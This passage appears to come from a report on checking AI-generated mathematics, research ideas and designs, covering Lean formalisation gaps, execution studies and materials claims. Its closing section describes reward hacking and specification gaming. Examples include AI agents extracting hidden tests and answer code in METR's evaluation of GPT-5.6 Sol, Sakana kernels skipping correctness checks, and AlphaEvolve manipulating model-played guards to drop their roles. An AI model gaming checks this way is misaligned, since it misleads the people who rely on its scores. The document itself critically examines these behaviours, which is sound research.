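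Both results follow from how people usually run autoformalisation. The system starts with a formal statement and a written proof. It drafts a formal proof using the written one as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts. As in FunSearch's similar loop, success depends only on what the checker tests, and Lean tests whether the draft proves the statement, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

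### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI said an unreleased model had proved that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. Mint reports that the solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 more to formalise and verify. OpenAI published a paper and a set of Lean files, which it described as formalisations of the paper's results.

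Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ. Their first example concerns a lemma, a smaller result used on the way to the main one. It starts with a smooth function F on a torus, the surface you get by joining the opposite edges of a square. The lemma then constructs a second function, G, whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F. It has to show that G doesn't vary too wildly, given limits on how wildly F varies. The two versions are:

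- in the paper, ‖G‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in the Lean code, ‖G‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖G‖ₘ is the largest value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order *m*, and C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The paper claims that the bound holds with limits on four more derivatives of F than of G, but the Lean code proves it only with limits on five more. The Lean result is weaker because it assumes more to reach the same conclusion.

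The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the paper because it uses a different method. Both arguments split F into waves, where a wave of frequency *k* (a pair of whole numbers) ripples faster as |*k*| grows. Building G means dividing each wave by a number that may be small, which can enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|. In the paper, limits on four extra derivatives make the waves shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)⁴. The division weakens this to 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, which in two dimensions is still fast enough for the total to stay finite. The Lean proof first uses one derivative to offset the division, then applies a general result that needs four more.

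The second example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the fluid's velocity, while the Lean bound also depends on a measure of how sharply the velocity changes. Bastounis and colleagues say that neither bound converts easily into the other. The Lean code also uses a different proof, which avoids a theorem that the paper cites.

Neither discrepancy shows that anything is false. F is infinitely differentiable, so a fifth derivative is always available, and Lean has checked that the formal proof works with the weaker bounds. The bounds in the paper may also be correct, as may the rotation argument for matrices. Bastounis and colleagues state in a disclaimer that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, only about its translation into Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that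 Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. According to the same article, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

That reply is compatible with everything Bastounis and colleagues found, but anyone who gives it has to accept their main point. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one of them, and the paper still needs referees. Readers who want to know whether fluids can develop singularities can rely on the Lean proof once experts have confirmed that its statement is the right one, but they can't cite the Lean code for the four-derivative bound if they want to use that bound in a new paper.

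The comparison also shows that AI systems can help find such mismatches. GPT-6 Astra identified the missing derivative in under three and a half minutes. However, the request included the researchers' suspicion that the lemma was mistranslated, and a system given such a hint may report problems that aren't there. Bastounis and colleagues checked both examples by hand, work they call delicate and very time-consuming.

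### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* gives the total length as 249 pages, which experts could hope to read closely.

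OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from a run in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. This time many results had no formal proof. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claims to have formalised 300 of the main results, while Infobae gives the share as about 42 per cent. The two figures agree if each manuscript has one main result, since 300 is 42 per cent of 722. On that count, the other 422 manuscripts have only written arguments.

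OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says a sign error (a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse) invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

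OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and a fix to one outdated citation. Lee goes further, saying some of the changes corrected mistakes that invalidated the results.

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4 per cent) have been withdrawn, but this is not an error rate, because nobody has checked the rest. If 5 per cent of the 422 unformalised manuscripts contained a serious error, about 21 would be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. Errors are also likely to come in groups, because the manuscripts build on one another. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said he wasn't surprised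 that one error had spread to several manuscripts, and that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first.

Mathematicians have been slow to check the rest partly because of the writing. Lee reports that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished articles.

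The volume is also a problem. The guide to the collection alone is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the thirty had a formal proof.

OpenAI publishes corrections as new versions, keeps the earlier ones public, and maintains a history file on the code-sharing site GitHub where readers can look for changes. Infobae still counts three withdrawals in an article published after its first report. The unchanged count is only weak evidence that the other manuscripts are sound, since mathematicians quoted in the same article expect that understanding them all could take months or years. Anyone relying on one of them should check its current version first.

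### Auditing a machine-checked proof

People should begin by checking the formal statement and its definitions, since Lean cannot check whether they express the intended claim. The best auditor is someone who knows the field and had no part in the translation. One good method is to write the statement in Lean before looking at the one supplied, then compare the two. The auditor should follow each definition down to standard ones in Mathlib and try it on easy cases. For example, a definition of "smooth flow" is wrong if it excludes a fluid at rest. The auditor should also check that something satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes.

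The amount of work depends more on the statement than on the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a minute to read. A statement about Navier–Stokes has to specify what counts as a solution, how smooth the starting flow must be and what outside forces may act on it, and a mistake in any of these could replace the famous problem with an easy one.

The auditor should then look for added assumptions. Lean lets a writer put `sorry` in place of a missing proof or declare new axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` introduces. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, so anything else on the list needs an explanation. The auditor also has to read every condition in the theorem, because the command won't reveal an assumption written there. If a theorem begins "suppose that the following estimate holds",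 its proof can be correct even if the estimate is false.

Next, someone other than the producer should run the checker on their own computer, with their own copies of Lean and Mathlib. A screenshot or a line in a press release is not enough, and even the producer's files should be handled with care, because Lean files can contain code that runs during the check. To help with this, the auditor can give a tool called Comparator a trusted version of the statement, and Comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement and uses only the permitted axioms. Lean's public leaderboard for formalisation problems uses Comparator to verify solutions automatically. These checks are impossible if the proof is secret. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical footing, but it has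 withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it.

The last step is to compare the written proof with the formal one. A reader should match each main lemma with its formal counterpart and check that the assumptions and conclusion agree, including details such as the number of derivatives. An AI system can suggest differences, but a person must confirm each one. Lean's check covers the lemmas that match, and a referee has to read any part that differs or has no counterpart as if nobody had run Lean. Readers who hope to learn from the argument or build on it need this step, though those who only want to know whether the theorem is true can skip it.

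## Testing ideas and designs by carrying them out

Lean can show that a proof is valid, but no program can show in the same way that a pump will last, that two chemicals will react as planned or that a new research method will beat the old one. Somebody has to try out most candidates. Trials take time and money and can be dangerous, so people usually start with cheap tests and spend more only on the candidates that pass.

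### From desk review to full use

Suppose an AI system has designed an irrigation pump and claims that it lifts 40 litres of water a minute to a height of 10 metres on 50 watts of power. An engineer can reject that claim without building the pump. The power needed to lift water is its density times gravity times the flow times the height, so even a perfect pump would need about 65 watts. If the claim had been 90 watts, she would have needed other tests.

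| Stage | What it could show about the pump | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Desk review: experts read the design | The claim breaks a law of physics, or a similar pump failed years ago | Anything the readers don't think of |
| Simulation: a computer models it | Which of 1,000 blade shapes moves the most water | Anything left out of the model, such as sand |
| Bench test: someone builds one and tries it | The flow and power use of a real pump in clean water | Differences between pumps, places and users |
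| Pilot: a few real users try it | Sand wears out the seals, and farmers can't get spare parts | Rare or slow failures, and effects that appear only at scale |
| Full use | The water table falls when every farm has one | What would have happened without the pump |

A pilot without failures is often weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If 30 farms use the pump for a season and none breaks down, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, because at that rate all 30 pumps would last the season about 4 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 pumps to run for a season without a failure.

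Early tests can also eliminate good candidates. In June 2026 OpenAI and Molecule.one, a company that runs an automated chemistry laboratory, announced an improvement to a reaction that chemists use to make drug-like molecules. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 had proposed adding a mild oxidant. sjastrzebski writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the model had doubts about the additive that worked. Comparing the proposals only on paper would probably have eliminated it.

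The laboratory could try unlikely ideas because each trial used only millionths of a litre. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* says that the laboratory ran 10,080 reactions and that the average yield (the share of the possible product obtained) rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. Because very small volumes can give different yields from larger ones, chemists then repeated 14 representative reactions by hand at ordinary laboratory scale, and 11 gave higher yields with the additive. These repeats do not show how the reaction would behave in a factory.

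### What happened when researchers tried AI ideas

The best evidence on how much a desk review can miss comes from the Stanford study whose proposals Gupta and Pruthi later searched for copying. In its first stage, 49 researchers contributed ideas about language technology, and 79 reviewers scored those ideas alongside AI-generated ones. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026).

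For the second stage, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) paid other researchers to carry out the ideas. Each participant chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, after working an average of 103 hours. A new group of 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

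These are the average scores of the 43 ideas, out of 10, before and after the experiments:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 points on novelty and 1.88 on effectiveness, while the human ideas' scores barely changed on either. Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ideas. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures. If the second group of reviewers had just been harsher, scores for both kinds of idea should have dropped by similar amounts.

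The study by Si and colleagues shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it is much less certain that they ended up worse than the human ideas. Human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, and if we count each review as separate evidence, the difference is statistically significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score. But reviews of the same paper are not independent, since four people who read about one failed experiment will all mark it down. If the scores that *m* reviewers give one paper have a correlation of ρ, they count as only *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent reviews. With 4.2 reviews per paper, the 181 reviews would count as about 92 if the correlation were 0.3. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews and counted each idea once, none of the final differences was significant.

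### Why the scores fell

Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the proposed method would work. One wrote that "Conceptual Pivot Prompting", an AI-generated idea, would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful", but added that it might just as well be ineffective. After the experiments, reviewers could judge the results. One gave "Empathetic Cascading Networks", also AI-generated, a low score because it hardly improved on simply asking the model to be empathetic. Reviewers also began to notice when methods needed a lot of computing power or hadn't been compared with existing ones, problems they had almost entirely overlooked in the written proposals.

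Reviewers had given some AI proposals credit for work that proved impractical. One proposal said native speakers and cultural experts would rate a model's answers, which a reviewer called a potential major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for having no human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of substitution for six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores, so the substitutions explain only a small part of the gap.

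The drop in novelty is odd, since running an experiment doesn't change how original an idea is. Perhaps the later reviewers noticed resemblances to earlier work once they had a full paper and working code to examine. That would fit Gupta and Pruthi's finding that reviewers had missed copied methods in the same system's proposals. The system had also picked its ideas from a much larger number by how good they looked on paper, which favours ideas that look better than they are.

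A difference in effort probably doesn't account for much of the gap between the AI and human ideas. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ones, but reviewers rated the code equally good for both groups and thought that both had followed the original proposals about equally closely. The team also dropped one project because the idea was too vague for anyone to carry out as written. That is evidence about feasibility, but the averages leave it out.

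For most measures, an idea's score on paper was only weakly correlated with its score after the experiments. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting on paper tended to excite the later reviewers less. An organisation that funds the top tenth of its AI proposals by their scores on paper may therefore be choosing little better than at random. Still, two AI ideas that Si and colleagues picked at random as examples scored 5.0 and 4.8 overall after the experiments, well above the average of 3.97 for human ideas.

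### Whether newer systems do better

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current systems or other fields. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with a newer model. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, says that generated ideas "often degrade after implementation", but it cites only one work when it first makes that point, so it hardly counts as new confirmation.

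More recent studies address related questions. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares economics research by AI and by people, and finds the AI work weaker by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution. This agrees with the direction of the Stanford scores after the experiments, but the study covers a different field and does not follow the same ideas from proposal to result. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers rated the feasibility and expected success of AI proposals and real papers from 2026 without knowing which was which. Nobody carried out the proposals, so their ratings are predictions.

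Researchers avoid execution studies because they are expensive, and *IdeaScientist* (2026) also objects that they mix up the quality of an idea with the skill of whoever implements it. Random assignment helps when comparing two groups, because skill should even out between them on average, but it can't help someone testing a single idea. If one team fails to make an important idea work, it may be worth asking a second team to try before giving up on it.

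*HindSight* (2026) tests ideas with less effort than carrying them out. It generates ideas as if from an earlier date and checks whether researchers later published similar work. By this test, AI judges gave too high a rating to ideas that merely sounded novel. However, the method gives no credit to good ideas that nobody else pursued.

For each of 26 research ideas, Li and Chen showed a judge two versions, one that researchers had tested and a rewrite that nobody had tested. The judge saw only the text and preferred the untested version in ten pairs. Those rewrites are untested, so some may turn out to be better. But a researcher who has seen an experiment fail may add an awkward step or drop an attractive one, and a reader who doesn't know about the failure could easily mistake that change for a weakness.

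### Two designs that evolution produced

People can often simulate a physical design before building it. NASA engineers did this when they used an evolutionary program to design one of the antennas for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006. The program generated each candidate antenna from instructions to extend or bend a wire, then scored it with software that calculates how radio waves behave around wires. The winning design looked like a badly bent paper clip, a shape an engineer would have been unlikely to draw.

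In *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) explain how they guarded against designs that would work only in simulation. A workshop can't bend wire to exactly the right angle, so the program scored each antenna several times with small random errors in its shape and kept the worst score, which penalised designs that depended on perfect angles. The team then built the antennas and measured them on a model of the satellite, in a room that absorbs radio echoes. A pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, against 38 per cent for a pair of the conventional design. The evolved antennas later worked in orbit.

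NASA also changed the planned orbit during the project, so the antenna the team had already evolved no longer met the requirements. The engineers revised the scoring and evolved a new antenna in about a month.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit to tell a low tone from a high one. Instead of simulating each candidate, he loaded it onto a chip whose connections a computer can rewire, played the tones and measured the output. After several thousand generations, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly. It used fewer than 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock, the steady signal that synchronizes ordinary digital circuits.

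Nobody could fully explain how the circuit worked. Some cells had no apparent connection to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only within the roughly ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. The evolved circuit used electrical quirks of that particular chip, much as the oscillator from the same university had used a nearby monitor.

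A real test can reveal things that a simulation would miss. Thompson's circuit worked, although a simulator of ordinary digital logic could not have predicted it. His test was narrow because it used one patch of one chip in one room. The antenna program varied the conditions that would vary in practice, and the physics of wires is understood well enough to trust the software. Thompson later did something similar by scoring circuits on several chips at different temperatures, and he obtained one that was far more robust. Anyone planning a bench test can do the same by listing what will differ between the laboratory and real use, then changing those things on purpose.

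### New materials, or old ones misread

Antennas and circuits are easy to measure, but it can be hard to tell what a chemistry experiment has produced. This became clear after *Nature* published two papers about AI and new materials in November 2023.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystals are stable. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other compounds with the same ingredients has lower energy, since otherwise it would tend to break down into those compounds. GNoME proposed 2.2 million structures, of which about 380,000 met the strictest test. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them, which is good evidence that the predictions can be right. But because those 736 were made without GNoME's help, they may not be representative of the rest.

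In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined samples of the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that nobody would use in a product. The chemists preferred to call the entries proposed compounds rather than "materials", because to a chemist a material is something with a use. Their criticism shows that a stable structure in a database is several steps away from a new material, even if the energy calculations were right.

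In the second paper, researchers in Berkeley, California, described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that chooses recipes for predicted compounds, mixes the powders, heats them and analyses the product with X-rays. If the first recipe fails, it tries another. They reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted. A more recent news report, IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, gives the count as 36 out of 57.

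Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined every reported success and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Software had fitted the X-ray patterns, often badly. Their most interesting objection was that the real samples might be disordered. In the predicted compounds, each metal had its own positions, like one metal on the white squares of a chessboard and another on the black, but in a real sample the metals may be scattered over all the squares at random. They judged that about two-thirds of the supposed new compounds were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew.

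The predictions missed this partly because such calculations usually describe a crystal at absolute zero, where the stable arrangement is the one with the lowest energy *E*. In a hot furnace, the stable arrangement is the one with the lowest *E* − *TS*, where *T* is the temperature and *S* is the entropy, which is higher for random arrangements. Randomly scattering equal amounts of two metals over a set of sites adds up to *k* ln 2 of entropy per site, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C, this lowers *E* − *TS* by about 0.08 electronvolts per site, which can make the random arrangement more stable if the orderly one has only slightly lower energy.

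Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, accepted that a person could have analysed some samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did mix and heat the powders without supervision, so the demonstration succeeded in that narrower sense. But the claim to have made new materials depends on the X-ray analysis. When a machine both makes something and identifies it, someone independent should check the identification, starting with the raw measurements.

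### Molecule.one's October experiment

Molecule.one's next project shows how a physical test can uncover what a desk review misses. On 2 October 2026, the company and Google asked two systems, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's Maria, to find a valuable new one-pot reaction, in which all the steps take place in a single container. Within three days, the systems proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that the pieces on either side would join through a carbon-carbon bond. Many drugs contain structures of that kind.

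IT之家 gives the fullest timeline. On 12 October Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later, and Maria finished analysing the results six days after that. Some promising intermediate products had formed, but the nitrogen had not come out as planned. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other. Neither the systems nor the chemists who checked the plan had noticed this.

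One of the planned experiments had worked, and it didn't use the incompatible pair. The chemists ran their own checks, then went back to the systems for another round, with the troublesome ingredient replaced and other conditions changed. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports 37 successes in 96 attempts. In the last round the robots ran the complete one-pot process seven times, and it worked six times. By 1 November the team had found that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds.

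Nearly all 384 trials in the first round used the same two ingredients, so they amounted to one test of that combination, repeated hundreds of times. Mixing the two ingredients on their own beforehand would probably have exposed the problem in a day. The experiment that succeeded was valuable because it differed from the others. Before running a large batch, it makes sense to separately test any assumption that all the trials share.

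The figure of 37 out of 96 also isn't the reaction's success rate, because the team deliberately varied the conditions to see which worked and expected some to fail. Six out of seven is closer to a test of the finished method, but seven runs are very few. A process that worked only half the time would still succeed in at least six of seven runs about 6 per cent of the time.

Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says that the systems "conceived and validated" the process in 31 days and calls the discovery near-autonomous. "Conceived" is fair, judging by the published timeline, but "validated" leaves out a good deal of work by chemists, who found the incompatibility that had ruined the first round and carried out checks before the next one. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна adds that the models invented facts when they interpreted scientific papers. All these accounts rely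 on the companies and their preprint, so someone else still needs to repeat the result.

Inc. Russia reports that the team made 52 compounds, 39 of which have no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, and that the process uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative. Absence from two catalogues is only weak evidence that a compound is new. The cheaper reagent is promising for manufacturers, but the process still has to work at industrial scale, where heating, mixing and purification are harder, and nobody has yet tested it there.

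### Feasible for whom

Molecule.one could run 384 experiments in a few days because it owned the robots. Most people who receive a proposal from an AI system must consider whether they can carry it out themselves. A cancer research case, which *Nature* described in September 2026 and Infobae retold, shows how much this matters.

Anna Pertl is a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She studies MYC, a protein that is not properly regulated in most cancers and that drug developers have failed for decades to control. In July she asked Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates scientific hypotheses, for ways to target it. Overnight the system read more than 700 papers, generated 108 strategies and discarded all but one.

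Clusters of proteins help switch on the gene for MYC, and a company that Pertl's supervisor had co-founded was looking for ways to dissolve them. The surviving idea, which came from Co-Scientist, was instead to glue the clusters together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. This surprised the laboratory, and a colleague said they had never thought of anything like it.

Pertl and that colleague had already spent nearly an hour correcting how the system interpreted the question. It had treated the protein clusters as the drug instead of the target. Its interpretation also had the clusters always switching genes on, when some switch them off. A less experienced user might have missed these errors and received 108 answers based on them.

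Some weeks later Pertl ran the same request again but specified the time and budget of a doctoral project. Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. This shows that the first answer had not addressed whether the work could be done within those limits, which Pertl would have had to settle before starting. The second answer was also an untested prediction, and the system may have been wrong to reject everything. It is not evidence against the biology of the original idea, which nobody has tested.

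Whether an idea can be carried out depends on skill as well as money and time. Ross King, a computational biologist at the University of Cambridge, told *Nature* that AI-written laboratory protocols are usually not very good and resemble recipes. An experienced scientist can fill in what they leave out, but a beginner may fail with the same instructions. Anyone judging whether a candidate is feasible should therefore state what budget, equipment, skills and time they are assuming, preferably before the system starts generating ideas. A drug company might reasonably spend two years finding out whether gluing the clusters together stops MYC, while a student with a thesis to finish should probably choose a different project.

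## Telling a good solution from one that exploits the score

A candidate solution can pass every test and still be useless, because tests measure only part of what people want. The simulated creatures that fell over instead of walking had excellent scores for speed. Researchers use the term *specification gaming* for meeting the stated measure of success in a way that defeats its purpose. When an AI agent does this to earn a reward, they also call it reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks built to detect reward hacking, found it in two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

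A surprisingly high score means either that the solution is very good or that the scoring is faulty. Automated search makes a scoring fault a more likely explanation than people tend to expect, because a search may try thousands of candidates and keep whichever scores highest. If even one candidate scores highest because of a fault, the search will keep it. Exploiting a fault is also often easier than solving the problem.

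### Perfect scores that came too quickly

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who use evolutionary programs. In one, a system for repairing faulty software varied the code and compared its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although all of them were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare with, so every other candidate in the population then got full marks too.

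In 1997 a researcher named Feldt used an evolutionary search to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. A hook catches a cable, and the software controls how hard the cable brakes. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, which made Feldt suspect the simulator. The solutions braked so hard that the force became too large a number for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

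The same suspicion can be wrong. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for choosing one of several input signals and passing it on. The set had fewer rules than the task seemed to need, so the team expected to find a bug. They tested every possible input, and the rules gave the right output each time. Fewer rules were enough because the set relied on the order in which the software applied them.

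Researchers volunteered these stories because they were surprising, so they can't tell us how often high scores are false.

### Sakana's hundredfold speed-up

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, the standard software for such work (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

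Outsiders tested the kernels and could not confirm this. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle bug in the code. Sakana then admitted that its system had exploited a memory fault in the scoring software, which let some kernels skip the correctness check. Without that check, a high speed means very little, because a program can run faster by skipping the work it is supposed to do.

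The company thanked the reader who had tested the kernels, and it deserves some credit for making that testing possible. But the fault was in its own evaluation code, and its in-house tests had missed it. A rough estimate of each kernel's minimum running time might have shown earlier that something was wrong. There is a minimum because a chip can't finish a calculation before it has read the numbers from memory, and any measured time below it is wrong.

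### Loose checkers in mathematics

Even mathematical checkers can have gaps. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 67 problems from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions by writing programs. It describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up.

One common cause was a checker that tested a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the checker tests it only at whole numbers. The function x² − x equals −¼ at x = ½, but it passes because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number.

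The first problem the team tried went wrong in a similar way. It asks for a curve that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the curve's size. Mathematicians had already proved that no curve can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with highly irregular ones that got impossibly high scores. The scoring code estimated areas numerically, and spikes in the right places can make such estimates badly wrong. The team says that if it tried again, it would allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, whose areas are easy to calculate exactly.

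AlphaEvolve also attempted a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its instructions were to find a construction that worked on an *n* × *n* grid for every *n*, but the evaluator scored it only when *n* was a perfect square. The resulting program was optimal for perfect squares and inconsistent for other values of *n*. It used no trick, and it does answer the original question, about a 2025 × 2025 grid, because 2025 is 45². But its perfect score did not show that it worked for every *n*.

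In one case, a correct solution scored lower than an exploit, so anyone judging by score alone would have rejected it. Georgiev and colleagues invented a puzzle in which a player questions guards, some of whom lie, and then opens one of three doors. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110, and cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee $110, but they earned only $83 on average because the models made mistakes with the complicated wording. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then exploited the models with messages that made them drop their roles and tell the truth, which raised the average to the full $110.

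### Three measurements of one model

How people treat exploits can greatly change a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks.

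METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

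| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour was the same in all three. To see how this happens, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 40 per cent if we exclude the tasks it cheated on.

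METR's usual rule is clearly right for judging the submissions, because a program that copies the expected answer hasn't done the task. It may be too harsh as a measure of ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model cheats on typical tasks, when it may cheat mostly on the ones it finds hard. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

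METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Anyone publishing a measurement like this should report how often cheating occurred and the result under each rule, as METR did.

### The best of many is worse than its score

High scores mislead even when nothing exploits the checker. If a checker's errors average out to zero, the highest-scoring of many candidates still probably had an error in its favor. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take such estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect their choice to turn out worse than estimated. If three options are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85.

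Real candidates differ in quality, so let a candidate's score be *s* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is its true quality and *e* is the error. Suppose *q* and *e* are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
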